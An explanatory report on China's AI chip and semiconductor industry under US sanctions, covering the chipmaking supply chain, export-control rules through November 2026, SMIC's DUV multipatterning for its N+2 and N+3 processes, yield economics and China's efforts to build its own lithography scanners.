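# China's semiconductor and AI chip industry under sanctions

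## Why does China make its own AI chips, and what does making one involve?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for matrix arithmetic, the long runs of multiplication and addition that train an AI model and later produce its answers. The American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators sold outside China, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. Chinese internet companies and laboratories used to buy from Nvidia too. In October 2022 the United States began blocking sales of the best accelerators to China, and it has since extended the restrictions to more types of chipmaking machines and to the memory that sits beside the processor.

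The Chinese state has paid for chip factories for decades, but Chinese electronics companies mostly preferred foreign chips, which were better and often cheaper. American sanctions on two telecommunications companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei from 2019, gave them a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips by showing how quickly foreign supply could stop. Today Huawei and several smaller firms design accelerators in China, and their main domestic manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker.

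No country makes an advanced chip alone. Making one takes a series of specialised steps, and a few companies outside China hold nearly the whole market for most of these steps.

### From design file to server

Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022, is a convenient example because analysts measure computing capacity against it. One H100-equivalent is the rated throughput of one H100.

Engineers write code that describes what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software works out where to put each transistor, the tiny switch that digital logic is built from, and how to wire the transistors together. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many for anyone to draw by hand. Nearly all the software for designs this advanced is sold by Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but largely American. The finished layout goes onto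 photomasks, quartz plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

Nvidia owns no chip factory. Like Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, it sends its designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. A foundry offers several process nodes, which are generations of chipmaking technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, though the names no longer measure any part of the chip. Nvidia's H100, for example, uses a 5nm-class process from the foundry TSMC. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, and each transistor uses less energy. Around the 16nm and 14nm nodes, the industry also replaced the transistor's flat channel with an upright fin and wrapped the controlling gate around three sides of it, which reduces current leakage. This design is called a FinFET, and American export rules use it to distinguish advanced logic chips from ordinary ones.

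Making a chip starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure crystalline silicon 300 millimetres across. The biggest suppliers are two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco. The usual measure of a factory's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month.

Next comes lithography, the printing step. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, the photoresist, and a scanner projects the photomask's pattern onto it. The finest pattern that one exposure can print follows a simple formula:

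half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. k₁ stands for everything else about the process, and for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nm, and the best reach an aperture of 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. With k₁ at 0.28, that gives a half-pitch of about 40 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nm and reach about 13 nm, even with a smaller aperture of 0.33.

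ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines and the leading maker of advanced DUV ones. China cannot buy EUV machines. One DUV exposure is too coarse for a fine layer, so China's foundries rely on multipatterning, which builds the layer from several exposures or deposition and etch steps. Every extra step takes time and adds a chance of error.

The exposure leaves only a pattern in the resist. Etching machines cut that pattern into the material underneath, usually with a reactive plasma, and deposition machines add the next film, sometimes a single layer of atoms at a time. Other tools polish the surface flat, check for defects or implant the impurities that set the silicon's conductivity. The cycle repeats for dozens of layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above. A wafer may spend three months in the factory. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam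 Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron lead in etching and deposition. KLA, also American, leads in inspection. Advanced factories everywhere use these companies' machines, which gives Washington leverage over factories outside the United States.

A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the single pieces of silicon that become chips. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a scanner can expose at once, and a wafer has room for about 60 of them. Yield is the share of dies that work. A yield of 80% gives nearly 50 good dies per wafer, while a yield of 30% gives 18 for the same processing cost. Larger dies tend to have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. Designers therefore include spare processor blocks. The H100's die has 144 blocks, and Nvidia's main version of the chip uses 132.

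A working processor die also needs memory that can supply it with data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, connected vertically through the silicon. The stacks sit beside the processor. Together, the stacks on an H100 hold 80 gigabytes and deliver more than 3 terabytes a second. SK Hynix of South Korea leads the HBM market, and Samsung and the American company Micron are the other large suppliers.

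Packaging brings the processor and memory together. TSMC mounts both on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. Some newer products use hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two chips or wafers directly and allows far denser connections than solder.

Eight packaged H100s usually go into one server, and Nvidia supplies the links between them. A supernode uses a faster network to join many more accelerators so that they work as one machine. Huawei sells its version as a SuperPoD. Programmers also need software that turns a model's arithmetic into instructions for the chip. Nvidia's platform for this, CUDA, has been in use since 2007, and Huawei's counterpart is CANN. Chinese chipmakers therefore have to replace Nvidia's software as well as its chips.

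### How China came to want its own supply

In 1990 the Chinese government launched Project 908, an attempt to catch up by building one large factory at the state-owned company Huajing in Wuxi, with technology from the American firm Lucent. Approvals, negotiations and construction lasted until about 1998. By then the factory's process, at roughly 1,000 nm, was several generations behind those of leading foreign factories, which had reached 250 nm.

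Beijing changed its approach before that factory opened. For Project 909, in the mid-1990s, the central government and Shanghai quickly funded a new company, Hua Hong, and brought in NEC of Japan as a partner. NEC supplied the manufacturing process, ran the plant and sold the output. Production began in 1999, less than two years after construction started. The plant made memory chips, but it lost a lot of money when world memory prices collapsed in 2001, and it turned to foundry work. China could now build a modern factory quickly, as long as a foreign company brought the technology and the customers.

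SMIC took the commercial route further. Richard Chang, a veteran of Texas Instruments, founded it in Shanghai in 2000 as a foundry with foreign shareholders and customers, and recruited many of its engineers from Taiwan. That year the State Council, China's cabinet, introduced tax breaks for chip and software companies. SMIC grew quickly but faced lawsuits from TSMC over trade secrets. It settled in 2005 and again in 2009, when it paid $200 million, gave TSMC a block of its shares, and Chang resigned. SMIC bought its important tools abroad, so it depended on foreign export licences.

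By 2013 China was spending more on imported chips than on imported crude oil. In June 2014 the State Council issued national guidelines that set targets of volume production at 16nm and 14nm by 2020 and world-class standing in the main parts of the supply chain by 2030. SMIC began 14nm production in late 2019. The guidelines also changed state funding for the industry by adding share purchases, made through the new China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, to grants and tax relief. They covered tools and materials too, but Chinese factories had little reason to risk lower yields with Chinese etching machines while they could buy proven American ones.

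An American ban on supplying ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, gave China a reason to make its own chips. ZTE had admitted in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea. On 16 April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It resumed business in July, after agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership. Within days of the ban, Xi Jinping called for faster breakthroughs in core technologies, and other Chinese companies began to count their American suppliers and build up stocks.

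Huawei was a larger target and better prepared. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled American technology only under licence. HiSilicon's president, He Tingbo, told staff that the backup chips they had spent years designing would now go into the company's main products. Huawei redesigned equipment around non-American parts and bought stakes in Chinese suppliers through an investment arm called Hubble. It could still order chips from TSMC because the listing covered American goods, but foreign goods only if American content made up more than 25% of their value, and TSMC's chips fell below that threshold.

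The Commerce Department closed this route on 15 May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Chips designed by Huawei now needed a licence if they were made with American tools or software, regardless of their American content. Every advanced foundry used such tools. In August the department extended the requirement to other companies' chips sold to Huawei, and in mid-September TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei. In December 2020 the department also added SMIC to the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse licences for items needed specifically to make chips at 10nm and below.

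This was the turning point because it left Huawei with advanced designs but no foreign factory to make them. SMIC had a large customer but could not get the foreign tools it needed to make Huawei's chips, so Chinese toolmakers gained buyers who had no better choice. In 2023, Huawei returned to the market with a 7nm-class phone chip made by SMIC.

### The controls in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, writes most of the relevant rules. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Many rules refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The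 group includes China and Hong Kong, which is treated as part of China, while the rules list Macau separately.

- 7 October 2022. The first broad controls covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the factories in China that need licences for their supplies: those making FinFET or newer logic at 16nm or 14nm and below, DRAM at 18 nm half-pitch or less, or NAND flash storage with 128 layers or more. Chinese-owned factories face a presumption of denial, and BIS decides case by case for multinationals. American citizens and companies also need a licence to support such production.
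- July and September 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands for ASML's more advanced DUV scanners. The Dutch government added two older scanner models in September 2024.
- 17 October 2023. The 2022 rule had caught only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia had sold China a version with slower links. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the repair: BIS dropped the link test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needs a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its density reaches 5.92. Below that lies a band in which exporters must notify BIS first. According to a law-firm summary, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*,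 it includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The licence requirement also follows Chinese companies to their subsidiaries abroad.
- 2 December 2024. BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and HBM to the controls, and put 140 more names on the Entity List, among them toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies. The memory rule applies above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, as WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, reported. An HBM3 stack, the type on the H100, reaches about 7. Two new foreign direct product rules cover chipmaking equipment from other countries and sales to certain listed companies.
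- 16 January 2025. With BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip at 16nm or 14nm and below is a restricted data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise. An approved designer is one way to do so, and a low transistor count is another. For packages without HBM, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives ceilings of 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The H100 has twice that.
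- April and May 2025. The government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia had made for China. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators, anywhere in the world, could break American rules.
- 15 January 2026. This is the one substantial loosening. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second get case-by-case review in place of a presumption of denial. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must certify that American orders will not suffer delays. Nvidia has since stopped shipping such chips to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved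 AI chips to China* (2026).

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. Until 27 January 2027, China is also suspending its ban in principle on exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium and antimony, according to 王 (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*.

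### The rule of 16 November 2026

All these controls covered the movement of goods, software and know-how, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules do not cover selling computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

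BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that opening. BIS filed it on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it took effect when published on 19 November, before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In line with an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI".

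The main provision, the new section 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips with "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS will review applications case by case.

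Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, in one data centre or several linked to work as one. The control does not cover smaller rentals, commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media companies, or HBM sold separately. It does apply when a data centre changes its use after buying the chips. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

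The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

BIS has given foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome its January 2025 presumption. The change affects chip designers that lack approved or authorised status, and the ways that remain depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A Chinese-owned designer that wants an advanced chip made in a third country will therefore need US permission more often.

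Finally, BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. An important exception is the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips, which still applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster.

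## How does SMIC make advanced chips without EUV lithography?

SMIC prints a coarse pattern with a DUV scanner, then uses deposition and etching to turn each printed line into two or four finer ones. By late 2025, this method had given SMIC a slightly higher transistor density than TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV. The extra steps make production slower and more expensive. They also add defects, which lower yields most for large dies such as those in AI accelerators.

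### What one exposure can print

The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print is k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, where k₁ is at least 0.25. For the best DUV scanners, this is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. Pitch, the full distance from one line to the next, is twice that, so its minimum is about 72 nm. Factories usually stop near 80 nm because the image loses contrast close to the limit. The same calculation gives a minimum pitch of about 20 nm for EUV, though scanners in production stop near 26 nm.

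The tightest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, have a pitch of 32.5 nm. An EUV scanner could print them in one exposure, but a DUV scanner could not print even every second wire in one exposure, because those wires are 65 nm apart, which is still too close.

### How to split a line

One way around the limit is to print and etch half of the lines, then print the other half in the gaps. If the second exposure lands slightly to one side, all the gaps come out uneven. Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this problem because the thickness of a film sets the spacing. To reach a pitch of 40 nm, for example:

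1. A scanner prints lines with a pitch of 80 nm, and an etching step trims them to a width of 20 nm. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats the wafer, including the sides of the mandrels, with a film 20 nm thick.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down until no film remains on the flat surfaces. A thin wall of film still stands on each side of every mandrel.
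4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Each printed line has now become two walls, with a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The walls serve as a mask for etching the pattern into the material below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle, using the first set of walls as mandrels for a second film. SMIC appears to make the transistor fins in N+3 this way, halving the printed pitch from 128 nm to 64 nm and then to 32 nm. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reconstructs these steps.

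The film produces even spacing only if the mandrels have the right width. In the example above, a mandrel 22 nm wide leaves gaps that alternate between 22 nm and 18 nm. Quadruple patterning has two rounds, and such errors can arise in each. In the tightest wiring layer of N+3, Ahmad and Wagner measured line widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with quadruple patterning.

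Self-alignment still requires some aligned exposures. The film wraps around the ends of each mandrel and forms a closed loop, but a circuit needs separate wires. The factory therefore has to cut the loops with further exposures, and cuts close together need separate masks because one DUV exposure cannot print them all. A dense layer may need three or more cut masks. EUV can often print the wires and the breaks between them together.

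Alignment errors also accumulate. If the lines and the cuts are each typically 2 nm out of place in random directions, the mismatch between them is typically √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 nm. The gaps between the tightest wires in N+3 are about 10 nm wide, so an error of a few nanometres can cut the wrong wire or leave a thin connection.

More steps mean more chances to ruin a die. If each step leaves 99.9% of dies unharmed, a hundred additional steps will ruin almost 10% of them. Every extra exposure also takes scanner time, so a factory with a fixed number of scanners finishes fewer wafers. SMIC does not publish cycle times for its advanced processes, but a common industry rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per mask. At that rate, ten extra masks would add ten to fifteen days to a wafer's time in the factory.

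### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC uses the names N+1, N+2 and N+3 for its processes beyond 14nm. In 2022 analysts found that SMIC had made a bitcoin-mining chip with a 7nm-class process, which Ahmad and Wagner identify as N+1. The chip's small, repetitive design suits an immature process.

SMIC's N+2 process reached the public in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone. N+2 is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7 process, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Huawei used N+2 for two more generations of phone processors, and SMIC has also used it to make Ascend accelerators.

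N+3 followed in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 phones. SMIC does all the patterning with DUV, and its toolset consists mostly of machines bought before 2022, plus some Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* and an earlier Tom's Hardware article on the Kirin 9030. In September 2025, certain SMIC sites were still receiving ASML's NXT:1980 scanners, which can make 7nm-class logic, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025).

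The Canadian firm TechInsights was the first to identify SMIC's new N+3 process. In December 2025, its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* described the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

SemiAnalysis published fuller measurements in June 2026. Ahmad and Wagner's team cut through a Kirin 9030 Pro and photographed the cross-sections with an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same with a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. I calculated the N+2 figures in the table from the percentage changes they give. "Cell height" means the height of a standard cell, the small block from which designers build logic.

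| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch between transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of lowest wiring layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Pitch of next layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of third layer (M2) | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 (scaled from cell size) | 113.4 | 107.7 |

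These measurements come from a few slices of one chip of each kind, so small differences mean little. TechInsights saw little change from N+2 in the fins, gate pitch or transistor shape, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, whereas Ahmad and Wagner found a gate pitch 9.5% tighter. Both firms found much tighter wiring.

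Finer lines account for only part of the density, and SMIC also adapted the cell layout to the process. Each transistor has only two fins, which reduces the cell's height but also the current the transistor can carry. The electrical contact sits directly on top of the working part of the gate, whereas TSMC's N6 process puts it to one side. Neighbouring cells share a narrow isolation gap. Ahmad and Wagner found just one type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, while TSMC offers N6 customers a dense type and a faster one.

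### Is it ahead of Intel, and is it 5nm?

The 32.5 nm wiring pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A, Intel's most advanced process in volume production. But that layer only connects transistors within a cell. Intel delivers power through the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front, so it can use wider wires and still fit in more transistors. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density 38% below that of 18A's densest cells. According to the research group Epoch AI, TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as N+3.

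The gap in energy efficiency is even wider. The Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core runs at 2.75 GHz, up from 2.5 GHz in its predecessor, made on N+2, and draws about 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work while drawing 1 watt. Apple's M1, a 2020 design on TSMC's N5, is 57% faster than Huawei's core at similar power. Some of that lead comes from Apple's better core design, since the M1 also does 35% more work per clock cycle. The whole phone performs like an Android flagship from about three years earlier.

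The new process shrank Huawei's middle-sized cores by about 22%, which helped Huawei fit a fourth one and two more graphics units into almost the same die area. Graphics speed rose by 70% to 79% in two standard tests.

Whether N+3 counts as "5nm-class" or "third-generation 7nm" depends on what one compares. Ahmad and Wagner use the 7nm label because SMIC developed N+3 from its earlier 7nm-class processes, and because its density matches that of N6, which TSMC derived from N7. N+3's density is about halfway between that of N7, at roughly 91 million transistors per square millimetre, and N5, at roughly 138 million. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* recounts that before the teardowns, observers guessed 5nm, 6nm or an improved N+2, since SMIC had published no roadmap that named these nodes.

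People close to the industry sometimes use a looser standard. ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026) reports that SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng argued that computing performance matters more than the nanometre label, and said that Chinese logic chips now perform at 7nm and 5nm levels. His claim does not conflict with the measurements, because a chip can reach a given speed with a larger die or more power. But it gives little information about how many chips SMIC gets from a wafer or how much electricity they use.

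### Why large dies are harder

The simplest model of yield treats defects as specks that fall at random across the wafer. The chance that a die has none is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

If 70% of 137 mm² dies work, the defect density is 0.26 per square centimetre. The die size is about that of the Kirin 9030, but the 70% yield is assumed for illustration, not measured. The table applies this defect density to larger dies and gives approximate counts for a 300 mm wafer, allowing for waste at the edge.

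| Die area | Comparable die | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9030 | 70% | 460 | 320 |
| 400 mm² | Ascend 950, one of two | 35% | 140 | 50 |
| 665 mm² | Ascend 910C, one of two | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| 800 mm² | Nvidia H100 | 12% | 65 | 8 |

Huawei's recent accelerators put two logic dies in each package. For the Ascend 950, its main accelerator of 2026, Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield. At the defect density in the table, a wafer would provide 25 working pairs of the smaller die, compared with seven of the larger one.

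Real factories can achieve higher yields than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster on some dies and leave others clean, and spare processor blocks make some defective dies usable.

Public yield figures for SMIC are mostly second-hand:

- **Ascend 910B, on N+2.** Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* relayed a claim of 20% but doubted it, because production at that yield would make little financial sense.
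- **Ascend 910C, on N+2.** In February 2025 the Financial Times reported nearly 40%, enough to make the product line profitable for the first time, with a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.
- **SMIC's "5nm" process, before its launch.** One news report, reposted as SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, gave an expected yield of about 30%. A Chinese leaker claimed 60% to 70%, but another leaker said that this was invented, as Wccftech reported.

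The 910C yield figure is the most useful because the die size is known. If it refers to single 665 mm² dies, it implies a defect density of about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly half the density in the table. At that density, about 58% of 400 mm² dies would work. The "5nm" figures came without a die size, which matters because a 30% yield on a phone processor would mean almost five times the defect density of the same yield on a 910C die.

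TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) predicted that low yields on large dies would keep N+3 from being viable for data-centre chips, although China might continue with it for reasons of national pride. Epoch AI nevertheless lists Huawei's Ascend 950 as an N+3 product and dates mass production of its first version to early 2026. Huawei evidently considers the yield good enough, but with few other suppliers, it may accept a yield that a TSMC customer would not.

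### Prices, capacity and profits

The pre-launch report on SMIC's "5nm" process also estimated that its price would probably be 50% higher than TSMC's. SMIC has not published a price for N+3 wafers. Low yield further raises the cost per working die. If a wafer costs 50% more and provides half as many working dies, each one costs three times as much.

SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that it could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative and expected memory, not logic wafers, to limit Ascend production. Liang and Li reported that fifteen chipmakers were competing for SMIC's 7nm-class capacity by July 2026, and considered that capacity a more immediate constraint than design ability (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers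 chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026).

Some production may move to other companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong because the government told it to. Huawei is also building its own factories.

SMIC is profiting from a shortage of chipmaking capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 36.1% from a year earlier, passing $3 billion for the first time, and its net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million. It used 93.7% of its capacity and raised wafer prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, with 90.8% coming from Chinese customers, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told reporters in November. Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until the middle or second half of 2028, according to *SMIC’s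 Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

These results do not show whether N+3 is profitable. SMIC does not report revenue from its 7nm-class processes separately, and most of its business is in older processes. Consumer electronics accounted for 44% of second-quarter revenue and smartphones for 17%, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). Even the "AI-related" demand that Zhao described in November included power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which do not need a 7nm-class process.

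### What N+4 and N+5 could add

SMIC has not published specifications for its next processes. Ahmad and Wagner worked out what would be physically plausible with DUV.

For N+4, SMIC could run four wires through each cell instead of five, reducing the cell height from 228 to 198 nm, and tighten the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm. Density would rise by about a fifth, to 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5, which entered volume production in 2020. The third wiring layer would need a pitch of about 35 nm. Double patterning can only halve DUV's 72 nm limit to 36 nm, so this layer would need quadruple patterning too. Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to N+4 to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028.

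N+5 would probably require moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. SMIC would have to thin the wafer, align patterns on the back with the transistors on the front, and add metal to the back. It could then space some of the front wiring farther apart and reduce the cell height to about 170 nm. Ahmad and Wagner estimate a density of 163.6 million transistors per square millimeter, similar to that of the faster, less dense cells in Intel's 18A, but at a much higher cost.

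TSMC plans to bring its 1.6nm-class process into production by 2028 and a 1.4nm-class one by 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to keep about twice the transistor density of SMIC's throughout this period.

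## Can China build its own lithography machines?

SMIC makes its most advanced chips mainly on scanners that China bought from ASML. China has begun to build its own immersion DUV scanners. According to reports in July 2026, a state-owned company in Shanghai had started production and planned to build only about five machines that year. China also has a prototype EUV machine, which had produced light but no working chips by December 2025. Most outside forecasts put a Chinese EUV machine fit for factory use in the second half of the 2030s or later.

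### What a scanner has to do

In an immersion DUV scanner, an argon fluoride laser emits pulses of 193 nm light. An illuminator shapes the light into a narrow slit and sends it through the photomask. A column of lenses then shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer. The mask and wafer sit on separate stages that move in opposite directions, the mask four times as fast, so that the slit of light scans the whole pattern onto one small field of the wafer. The wafer then moves into position for the next field.

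Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* describes lens surfaces polished to a roughness of less than a nanometre, and a film of water 1 mm thick that must flow at up to a metre per second without bubbles. The stages must hold their position to within a nanometre while moving at high speed. Sensors find marks from earlier layers, and software corrects the position of the next exposure. ASML gets nearly all its advanced optics from the German company Zeiss, but Chinese toolmakers cannot buy from Zeiss.

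ASML's best immersion machine of 2007 had the same numerical aperture as today's immersion models. Much of the later improvement was in overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another. Multipatterning needs much better overlay than the single exposures of a 28nm-class process. A scanner can therefore work well at 28nm but be too inaccurate for SMIC's tightest layers.

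Speed and uptime, the share of time a machine is ready to work, determine how many wafers a factory gets for its money. ASML's NXT:1980Di can expose about 275 wafers an hour. At 90% uptime, it would complete about 178,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If a new Chinese machine managed 100 wafers an hour at 60% uptime, it would complete about 43,000, and a factory would need about four of them to replace one from ASML.

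### SMEE's long effort

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build such machines since 2002. Its first state contract was for a "dry" 193 nm scanner, which has no water film, but it fell well short of that goal, and the government started a second programme in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a simpler 248 nm scanner before dropping it for lack of interest. In 2011 it built a prototype 193 nm scanner for 90 nm-class chips but sold hardly any, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMEE's lasting success was in packaging, which needs much coarser patterns. It moved that business into a new company, AMIES, in 2025.

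A toolmaker needs to run its machine in a working factory to find the machine's faults, but Chinese chipmakers had little reason to help while they could buy from ASML. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had verified the domestic scanners, and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its factory. Export controls have since given chipmakers a reason to take that risk.

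Reports about SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800, have been confusing. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had developed a 28nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. Two years later, a government contract for a SMEE machine with "800" in its model number revived the rumours, but later reporting suggested that this machine was a scanner that uses 248 nm light.

In November 2026 SMEE showed new machines for chip factories and for packaging. According to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), the company claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its factory systems were Chinese and that the systems were moving into volume production. A high domestic share makes a toolmaker less vulnerable to export controls, but it doesn't measure the machines' overlay accuracy or speed. The remaining foreign components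 can also include the ones that are hardest to replace.

### The immersion machines of 2025 and 2026

A younger company, Shanghai Yuliangsheng, delivered an immersion scanner to a chipmaker first. It belongs to a group of toolmakers linked to Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28nm-class machine, with volume production planned for 2027 at the earliest.

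Production apparently started sooner. On 27 July 2026 the American technology publication The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. Two days later Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations, so nearly everything known about its machines comes from unnamed sources.

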